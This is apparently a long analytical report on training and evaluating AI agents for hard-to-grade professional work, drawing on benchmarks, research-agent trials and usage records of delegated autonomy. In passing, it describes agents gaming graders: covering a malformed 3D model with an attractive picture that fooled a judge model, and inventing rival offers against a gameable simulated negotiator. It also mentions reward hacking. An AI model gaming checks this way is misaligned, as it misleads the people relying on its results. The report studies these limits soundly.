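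These purchases may mean that developers are gradually converting fuzzy work into checkable work. They began with mathematics and code, then moved to office software, and may reach strategy later. Patronus AI, which raised $50 million in June 2026, concentrates on tasks with objectively checkable results but says its next priority is tasks without them, according to Inc. Russia. It wants environments where an agent can work for up to ten weeks. Kourabi and Patel report growing spending on photography, music and design, where quality is largely a matter of taste. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mercor's founders want to disprove the claim, made by the banker Jamie Dimon among others, that AI cannot take over critical thinking and emotional intelligence.

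Most of this evidence is about intentions. Records from real companies could matter more. Micro1, another training firm, said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments, and Plato plans to send agents on real tasks to gather experience, according to Stanciuc. The manufacturer's archive might show which distributors paid late and which discounts kept a customer. Such records could provide actual outcome signals for decisions that a firm makes thousands of times. They would help much less with buying a distributor, which the manufacturer may do only once.

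A developer could also have another model play the distributor's owner and score the agent on the price they agree on. The score would be exact, but it would measure how well the agent negotiates with a model imitating a stubborn owner. If that model gives in whenever the agent mentions a rival offer, the agent will learn to invent rival offers.

The other reading is that developers are automating only the parts of each job that can be checked. Programming is the best place to test this, because it has attracted the most money and began with the best graders. A researcher at a newer AI company told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass a program's tests, but some are better designed, and that it is hard to grade the difference. If graders still fail to capture design judgement in programming, they are likely to miss similar judgement in banking too.

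Developers also seem to adjust their methods when graders are weak. Barber and Denain report that training on good examples is more practical than reinforcement learning when good attempts are fairly easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. Step 2 of the claim about advisers predicts that developers will fall back on imitation in this way. However, the examples are records of a model using software, so a model trained to imitate them would still act, like the one trained on 78 demonstrations.

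Kourabi and Patel think environments are central to progress in AI, but they expect models mostly to assist consultants and programmers in the near term. They expect more automation in short, repetitive work like that in call centres.

The market so far fits the second reading better, although the checkable part of these domains is large and growing. Halluminate's chief executive says that environments must become about twice as complex every six to eight months to keep improving the leading models. But added complexity doesn't make a task fuzzy. A contract task with 320 files is harder than one with 160, but a specialist can still look up the answer. Better evidence of conversion would be developers paying for tasks whose answers the task writers don't know, and scoring the attempts on what later happened.

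Neither reading supports the idea that developers build only advisers when they lack outcome signals. A model trained in the copied database changes records and corrects orders itself. In the purchase of the distributor, one system might collect the files, build the valuation, draft the contract and write to the lawyers without asking anyone. It would have high operational autonomy in most of the job and would only advise on the price and the timing, which the banker would decide.

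That division may not last. Once the system finishes two weeks of preparation in an afternoon, Branwen's argument about the drawbacks of requiring approval applies to the day the banker spends thinking about the price. The client will be tempted to accept the system's price, even though no one has trained the system on whether its past prices were right.

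## Tests of agents on professional work that is hard to grade

The client might be right to accept the system's price if the system had learned good judgement elsewhere. Developers train models heavily on code and mathematics, and this training also teaches planning, tool use and persistence after a mistake. If those skills carry over, an AI system could run the purchase of a distributor without having trained on one. That would be a third route to autonomy, besides substitute signals and customers who delegate anyway. Tests on professional work give some idea of how well the skills carry over so far.

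### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, asks where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. She also asks how much training in those areas improves performance on everything else. Developers could train at scale on more kinds of work if they could grade it automatically, and they would not need to if training in the gradable areas improved performance enough elsewhere.

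She warns against confusing work that is easy to check with work that has a definite answer. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it takes an experiment. Writing a poem to a list of constraints has no single right answer, but anyone can check whether the poem meets them. "Will farmers buy 10,000 of our pumps by 2030?" also has a definite answer, but finding it could take until 2030.

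There is some evidence that training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Toner notes that adding code to a model's initial training text improved its reasoning on problems unrelated to code. Reasoning models also learned to notice errors, back up and try again, which is useful almost anywhere. But she says researchers can't predict how well skill at one task will carry over to another, and often can't easily tell whether it did. She was unsure whether OpenAI's deep research agent reflected this kind of spillover or direct training on research. OpenAI's system card shows that it was at least partly direct training.

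Toner guesses that automatic grading will reach only a small share of what people want from AI. But she expects enough skill to carry over to many other fields that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples will produce excellent results there. She doesn't know how broad each set of examples could be. One set might cover managing an online business, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. The breadth matters a lot to the pump manufacturer, because somebody could assemble several hundred good examples of business decisions in general, but probably not several hundred purchases of pump distributors.

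In a forum comment, the researcher Jacob Pfau guessed that training on a checkable task would take 3 to 10 times as many examples to match direct training on a similar task that is hard to check. If so, developers could make up for the lack of a signal with more training data. But his example was training on olympiad problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs. Mathematics has much less in common with negotiating with the owner of a pump distributor, so the estimate may not hold for that kind of work.

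### Four tests and who built them

All four tests below come wholly or partly from companies that sell AI models or training data. OpenAI benefits if models look capable, while the data suppliers benefit if models look promising but still in need of more training.

OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers 44 mostly digital occupations. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and people, spending over an hour on each comparison. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review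 for Epoch AI, reports that the top score had risen to 74% by February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

GDPval's instructions contain everything the model needs to know, which is rarely true of instructions at work. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people.

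The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data supplier Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients, such as an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. On average, a project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first tried detailed rubrics but found them inadequate because work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards.

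When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. More time and better tools explain some of the gain. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety, the three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

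A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the early agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. An agent that can't export a video properly might still give sensible advice about buying a distributor.

Mercor's test comes closest to that purchase. *APEX-Agents* (2026) describes 480 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for 33 simulated offices. In one task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, working from files that also include documents about another client and privacy laws elsewhere. The tasks take experts about two hours on average. Most require a written answer, which a judge model checks against a rubric. In the version described in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), an agent passes only if its work meets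 every criterion.

The highest initial scores on APEX-Agents were 27.3% for banking, 25.9% for law and 22.7% for consulting. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports an overall score of 43.5% for a later model, Claude Opus 5. Mercor then revised the test in September 2026, so the 82.4% that its *APEX newsletter* lists for Gemini 4 Argon may not be comparable with the earlier scores.

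It is also hard to know whether the rise on APEX-Agents came from direct training, spillover or both. All 480 original tasks are public. Mercor, which wrote the test, advertises human-made and ready-made training data alongside the results on its *Model releases* page, so a developer whose model does badly can buy some.

Surge, another supplier, tested models in an environment it had built for training them. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a fictional retailer of computer parts. A judge model graded the work using rubrics that people had written. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks.

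Ritchie and colleagues sort the failures into five levels: using tools, planning, adapting, keeping to the facts, and common sense. Weak models mostly failed at the first two levels, while strong ones more often failed at the last two. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs". Several models found nothing and told the customer that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible search error and searched for the product names instead. In another task, GPT-5 had to identify which support tickets were about returns. It missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived.

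These examples suggest that general skills such as persistence carry over to new work before good judgement does. However, the levels are based on Ritchie and colleagues' interpretation of the failures, and the team had not yet counted how many failures fell at each level. The work was also not very fuzzy, since the task writers knew the right answers.

| Test | Who grades | Early score | Later score |
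|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, against human work | 47.6% | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators, against human work | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| APEX-Agents | Judge model with a rubric | 22.7–27.3%, by profession | 43.5%; 82.4% is the latest listed, after the revision |
| Surge's retailer | Judge model with a rubric | 57% (GPT-5) | 61% (GPT-5.2) |

Deep research benchmarks, which grade long reports against rubrics, have the same limitation as the last two.

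### The work that tests leave out

Wei points out that popular benchmarks mostly contain easily checked work, and the same is true of tests of professional work. Long jobs probably contain a larger share of hard-to-grade work than these tests do, so the tests are likely to overstate how well models would do whole jobs.

Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of checkable tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones, and 60% of a banker's tasks are checkable (all invented figures). The model would succeed at 60% of the banker's tasks. It would score 77.5% on a test in which 95% of the tasks were checkable. If a purchase required success at one checkable task and one fuzzy task, and success at one didn't affect the other, the model would complete only 24% of purchases.

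The Remote Labor Index is an example of this selection. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that evaluators would have to wait to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work that involved a team or conversations with the client. These choices were reasonable for a test that has to be repeatable, but they removed the projects with the slowest outcome signals. Brand and Burnham similarly criticize GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for giving the agent one fixed request, separate from any company's wider policies or strategy.

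Programming has this problem too, since tests don't measure how well the code is designed. The people who maintain a program may reject new code that passes every test, perhaps because it duplicates an existing function or will be hard to change later.

The Center for AI Safety measured a similar difference between automatic and human grading. It built a judge model to open each project's files and assess whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the judge to match the human acceptance rate for four earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones.

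| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but it overstated the new models' success rates by more than a factor of two. The Center for AI Safety thinks this is mainly because judges are bad at operating professional software. One project asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed, but it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. A judge that can't inspect the 3D model properly can assess only the picture. If a developer used that judge in training, the AI would learn to produce more such pictures.

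### Two research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), led from Princeton University, used a test that needs neither a rubric nor a known answer. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked each paper's authors to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables has changed in character. The graders had spent months on these questions, and the agents couldn't look up their findings.

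Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Their goal was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, got crashed machines working again and collected reviews by email. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

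The papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own, but dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the desired kind would work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called "a huge leap".

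Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They kept working on a crashed machine until it ran, but they were less persistent when an idea failed.

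This is the clearest evidence so far that engineering skill can carry over to a fuzzy project without good research judgement, because the same agent showed the skill and lacked the judgement in the same week. It is much weaker evidence about how often agents fail. If an agent could write an acceptable paper half the time, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%.

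Neither of the rejected papers came close to the standard, and the agents made similar mistakes. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. Two projects are enough to show that an agent that is a capable engineer may be a poor researcher, but not whether the same holds for other kinds of research, especially work that needs less originality.

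The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and Toner is a co-author. The agents had to produce a paper, so they could not report that they had failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then.

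The AI reviewers might one day help to train better researchers, because a reviewer that reliably recognised good research could grade it even when nobody could check the answer. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reviewers were detecting poor quality or would have rejected any paper. The most lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

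### Is the gap narrowing?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of models' output on over 6,000 text-based professional tasks. They found that models mostly improve gradually on many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. We would expect this pattern if skills spread from checkable work, but also if developers were training models directly on many kinds of work.

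Models are improving on checkable work too, so improvement on fuzzy work doesn't mean that the gap is narrowing. Comparing the four tests won't settle whether it is, because they differ in much more than how easy the work is to check. For example, the Remote Labor Index depends heavily on 3D and video software, while GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Scores by profession don't help much either. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives top scores of 67.3% for consulting and 55.7% for investment banking, although banking has a reputation for being more numerical. Every task in that test has an answer that a judge model can check, so the difference must have some other cause.

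A better study would test successive models on pairs of tasks from the same field that take about equally long, one easy to check and the other hard to grade. For example, one task might be to value the distributor from its accounts, and the other to recommend a price for it. Experts would have to grade both without knowing which model did the work. Without such a study, the evidence supports the claim that models are improving at some hard-to-grade work, but not that the gap between their performance on that work and on checkable work is narrowing.

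### Doing the work well and doing it alone

A system can produce good work on average and still need somebody to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long this checking takes on GDPval. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes. A professional who reviewed each GPT-5 attempt, and redid the work whenever it wasn't good enough, would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working without the model.

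Even if every attempt were good enough, the review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times, compared with about 90 times without a review. This is Branwen's argument about the time approval takes, using measured times instead of invented ones.

How dangerous it is to skip the review depends on the worst mistakes. Experts examined the tasks where GPT-5 did worse than a professional and rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if used. That is less than 2% of everything it produced. A reviewer might catch a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer before it is sent, but an agent working alone might send it.

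Working alone also requires consistency. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks for four attempts and can recognise a good one will get at least one success 99% of the time, but if the system works unsupervised, all four attempts will succeed only 24% of the time. Mercor (2026) measured consistency with the revised APEX-Agents. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model, but it solved only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. On some tasks, a model would carefully sort through confusing messages in one attempt and not look for the necessary information in another.

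None of these tests measures whether a model pursues goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted when its search found nothing, and GPT-5.5 covered up a bad 3D model with a good picture, but either behavior could have been a habit, like the overselling that Redwood Research described. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their agents' logs, but that isn't evidence about what the agents would do if someone tried to stop them. The experiments that blocked the proper way to do an office task are more useful for predicting that.

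Low scores don't prevent firms from deploying agents either. On the Remote Labor Index, a 15.8% chance of completing a $633 project is worth about $100, if successes are of average value. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, so a firm that gave it every project could easily lose money, even before paying anyone to check the results. But the early successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and web-based data displays, and a firm could delegate only those jobs while the average score was still very low.

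The manufacturer's directors could even let a system set the price for the distributor, but they would have no test score to guide them, because none of the four tests follows a decision until its results are known.

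## Records of how much autonomy users grant

A firm can let an AI system act on its own without a good test score, or require approval for every step even when the system scores well. Usage records are the most direct evidence of how much autonomy people grant. The large sets of records come from companies that sell agents, and they show what people asked for and approved, but rarely what happened to the work afterwards.

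The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code (Anthropic's agent for programmers) and the public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. For the API data, Claude examined a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a program or sending a message. It scored each call in context from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be working more independently, rather than following explicit instructions.

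### A million tool calls

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

Autonomy varied a lot by task. Calls that fetched patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether those trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

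Software makes up a larger share of agent use when we count tool calls than when we count tasks. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 calls to fix a bug, because it has to read files, edit them and run tests, but four to screen a job application. A firm that delegates one bug fix and 25 applications would generate 100 calls of each kind. Software would account for half of its tool calls but about 4% of its tasks.

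The 73% figure could be wrong in either direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, those that found no human involvement were nearly always right, but some that found involvement were wrong, so the true share of calls with a person visibly involved is probably lower. But a firm may review an agent's work in its own software, where Anthropic can't see it. The data also cover only Anthropic's models.

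The figure for irreversible actions applies to single steps. A recruiter's agent could open 200 applications and record a score for each, all reversible steps. But if the recruiter interviews only the top ten, the agent has still largely decided who won't get the job.

### What experienced users stop approving

At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is the work Claude does between two messages from the user). Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

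This fits Branwen's argument about the burden of approval, but the comparison may exaggerate how much individual users change. It includes only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Later figures will be hard to compare with these because the default mode has changed. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in a more automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On large companies' plans, someone still has to turn it on, so that administrators have time to review the change.

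In the API data, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One reason may be that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so some of the advisory behaviour in these records is deliberate.

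A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

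Users seem to keep the fuzzy part of the work and leave the crisp part to Claude. They would have to keep some of the fuzzy part however good the agent's judgement was, because someone who wants a website has to say what it is for. The split would be better evidence of distrust if users had rejected plans that Claude was ready to make.

### What each company counts as delegation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, classifies a conversation as automated if the user asks for a finished result with little further input. Working on a draft together and asking Claude to check or explain something count as collaborative. An automated conversation can still involve using Claude only as a tool. Asking it to translate a document, for example, counts as automated even if the user then checks every line and decides what to do with the translation.

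In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left to Claude's judgement. Translations and calculations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest. A calculation is easy to check, but it leaves little to decide, so a low score doesn't mean the user distrusted the result.

OpenAI's records mostly compare products. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compare the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work, with the use of ChatGPT. They acknowledge that this is only a rough guide to delegation. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, but so did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

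Three more records help show how much the autonomy users grant depends on the product. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) classifies 1.2 million sessions with Cowork, the office-work agent Anthropic launched in January. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* covers business customers. TechDefused's *AI agents are becoming thinking partners at work* summarises a study by Perplexity and Harvard of Perplexity's agent.

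| Record | Unit | Share related to software |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, late 2025 to early 2026 | Tool calls | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026 | Sessions | 56% writing, fixing or testing code; 17% operating software |
| Claude Cowork, May 2026 | Sessions | 8.7% development; 7% infrastructure |
| OpenAI's business customers, 2026 | Messages to agents | Nearly 75%, including the running of systems and agents |
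| Perplexity's agent | Queries | About 30%, from people who work in digital technology |

The last row groups users by job rather than by task, so it would include a programmer's holiday booking. The other rows differ mainly because programmers choose Claude Code and Codex, while people who need spreadsheets and slide decks choose Cowork. No single percentage shows what share of all delegated work is software.

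### Delegation in different occupations

People with more experience of Claude don't always delegate more to it. In the March edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used a February sample to compare people who had used its chat product for at least six months with newer users. The more experienced users were much less likely to hand Claude a task with a simple instruction, and more likely to work on it together. They also brought more work that required higher education. So the rise in automatic approval among programmers may not extend to other jobs.

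Differences between occupations suggest that routine work is easier to hand over. Customer service questions about payments and bills are common in automated API use. Translators mostly use Claude for reviewing and checking, according to Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026). Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey in the June edition, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers may be using Claude for other tasks.

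People also stay involved in better-paid work, steering Claude more as it does more. Anthropic sorted work conversations into three groups by the typical wage for the task. Users in the top group sent 1.53 times as many messages as those in the bottom group, and Claude's replies were 1.34 times as long.

### Why software leads

On the training view, coding agents are popular because developers can train them on tests. But software has other advantages that could also explain their popularity, and each explanation predicts something different.

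| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Developers can train on outcomes | Agents do well at code whoever uses them, and spread to other work as graders for it improve |
| Users can check the result | People delegate whatever they can judge cheaply, including essays and slides |
| Mistakes are reversible | People delegate drafts as readily as code, but keep control of sending, paying and signing |
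| Programmers adopted agents first | Other professions catch up as products and training reach them, even with the same models |

The records best support early adoption as the explanation. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already got more than half of their AI output, measured in tokens, from Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff got almost none. The share for legal and recruiting staff rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. Among OpenAI's business customers in June, Codex produced only 1.9% of the AI output of the average user in a legal job, compared with 26.8% for the average engineer. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the models' abilities mattered, similar people would use them similarly wherever they worked.

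OpenAI's staff had unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who built the product, so their usage may show what happens when most practical obstacles are gone. But tokens measure the amount of text, and an agent produces far more than a chatbot. The Next Web also points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, which profits when people use Codex.

Anthropic's data support the same explanation. Among conversations that used its Sonnet model, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher for autonomy than chat and Cowork conversations. The difference was especially clear for blog posts, which typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single request in Claude Code. Different people choose these products, but evidently users can either collaborate with the AI on the same kind of writing or delegate it.

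Blog posts also help separate the effect of training signals from the effect of easy checking. Their quality is a matter of taste, so developers have no outcome signal comparable to a program's tests, but the person who asked for a post can read it in a few minutes. People do delegate this kind of work, and content creation was the second most common use of Cowork, at 16.4% of sessions. This fits the idea that people delegate what they can check, although developers may have improved the writing with rubric rewards.

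Code written for non-programmers comes close to the opposite case, in which developers can train on the work but the user can't judge it. In sessions that produced code, Anthropic found verifiable signs of success 34% of the time for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. Many of the others presumably couldn't have reviewed the code line by line, so the model's training must matter too. But they could still run the program to see whether it worked, and the same tests are used to train the model. Software therefore can't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of the user's ability to judge the work.

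Requests from experts in the task also set off more actions, about 12 each, compared with five for novices. Experts may delegate more because they can recognise a bad result, or they may write clearer instructions. Slow checking can cancel the benefit of delegating. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* describes research at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford which found that handing work to AI could slow people down by 17.7% once they had checked the results.

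Reversibility explains little of the difference in agent use between software and other work. Even if all the irreversible actions in Anthropic's API sample came from outside software, they would make up only about 1.6% of non-software calls, so agents in other fields were also almost always doing things that someone could undo. That may be because firms don't let agents take irreversible actions, in which case reversibility could still limit how far delegation spreads. But it doesn't explain why agents write so much code and so few legal memos, since a draft memo is as easy to delete as a draft program.

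### Fuzzy fields where use is growing

Organisations have adopted agents quickly. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's active business users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% in June 2026. Some of the fastest growth was outside software.

| Work or users | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and outreach, Anthropic's API | November 2025 to February 2026 | Share of use at least doubled |
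| Trading and market monitoring, Anthropic's API | November 2025 to February 2026 | Share of use at least doubled |
| Writing and data analysis, Claude Code | October 2025 to April 2026 | From about 10% to 20% of sessions |
| Codex users in legal jobs, business customers | February to June 2026 | 108× |
| Codex users in recruiting, business customers | February to June 2026 | 41× |
| Codex users in engineering, business customers | February to June 2026 | 5× |

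The largest growth multiples start from very small numbers, which OpenAI doesn't give. If one lawyer in a thousand used Codex in February, 108-fold growth would bring the share to about 11%.

Sales and trading are also less fuzzy than they may seem. A trader knows within days whether a position made money, and a sales team soon learns which emails got replies. Law and recruiting are better tests, because a contract may go wrong years after signing, and nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

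But people in fuzzy jobs often delegate the less fuzzy parts. In OpenAI's data, 32% of recruiters' messages to agents were about running systems and other agents. In the Cowork data, a third of sessions were for business operations, such as combining updates into a report or reconciling spreadsheets. Anthropic gives the examples of a lawyer who uses Cowork to format and file documents, and a hiring manager who uses it to schedule meetings and summarise interview feedback. None of the published categories separates a lawyer who has an agent file papers from one who lets it decide whether to settle the case.

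The market for simulated offices was similarly divided. The growth in legal and recruiting use is strong evidence that missing outcome signals don't keep agents out of fuzzy professions, but much weaker evidence that people in those professions let agents make the judgements.

The experience of Anthropic's own staff shows how the pressure to approve agents' work unread could increase. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. An employee with a queue of waiting agents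 can leave them idle or approve more of their work unread.

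## Surveys and interviews with people who deploy agents

Usage records show how much people let agents do, but rarely why they don't let them do more. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) put such questions to the engineers who build and run agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, whose agents did work ranging from human resources to chemistry. They also received 306 responses to an online survey and based their main results on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

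These systems worked in 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. Respondents could skip questions, so each result has its own base.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent runs at most four steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Team uses an existing model without retraining it | 70% | 20 interviews |
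| People check the quality of the output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| A judge model checks the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |

Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation. But respondents could tick every method they used, so 74% is the share that included human evaluation. Of the six interviewed teams that used retrained models, five had trained them on examples, some only for certain clients. The sixth, a biomedical research team, was the only one to use a model trained for its work by reinforcement learning.

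### Where the person stands

One interviewed team uses an agent to help automate getting insurers' approval for medical treatments. Suppose a clinic wants approval for a knee operation. The agent looks up what the policy covers, reviews whether the operation is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It completes each stage by itself, but engineers set the order and aims of the stages. A judge model scores its own confidence in each answer and sends low-confidence answers to experts, who also check a random sample of the rest. The agent assists nurses, and a person makes or verifies the final decision.

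Outcome signals are slow here. The team learns of a mistake when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval, so the team spent months collecting and labelling cases to test the agent. Wei described this kind of slow preparation, although the team used it for testing, not training.

Another team's agent diagnoses faults in running software. It can read the system's records, write a report and propose a repair, but only an engineer can make changes. The agent only advises even though engineers usually find out quickly whether a repair worked, so a lack of outcome signals doesn't explain the restriction. A more likely reason is that a bad repair could shut down a service that customers rely on.

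Of the 20 teams, 16 define the sequence of tasks in advance, and only one lets its agent explore without a set plan. That agent moves programs to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in an isolated copy, and its changes must pass automatic checks before they reach the real system. This is only one case, but the agent with the most freedom has a good automatic check on its work and can fail safely.

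### Why the results trouble both claims

Most of these teams built their agents by writing instructions for a general-purpose model and connecting it to their data and tools, without training it on outcomes from their field. This counts against the training claim, because a firm can evidently get a system to carry out several steps of insurance or personnel work without such training.

However, many teams used models with plenty of other training, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude, so the interviews also fit the idea that general skills carry over from checkable work. The teams also avoided retraining for reasons other than a missing signal. They said that it took a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it whenever a new model came out, and two said that existing models were already good enough.

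This close supervision is a problem for a simple version of the demand claim. These customers wanted to hand over work, since 80% of respondents cited higher productivity as a reason for building the agent and 72% cited fewer hours of human labour. Yet most of their systems stop for a person within ten steps. Pan and colleagues found longer runs when they included prototypes and research systems, which suggests that firms could have given their agents more autonomy and chose not to. However, this compares different systems, and some of the prototypes were never meant for customers.

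Branwen's argument about the time that approval takes may also be weaker for this kind of work. Two thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for a result, and interviewees said that an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as a colleague. If the pump manufacturer's clerk needs a day to assemble a file on a distributor, an agent that takes five minutes and a manager who takes ten to review the file still save nearly the whole day. Dropping the review would save only another ten minutes per file, though that would add up over thousands of files.

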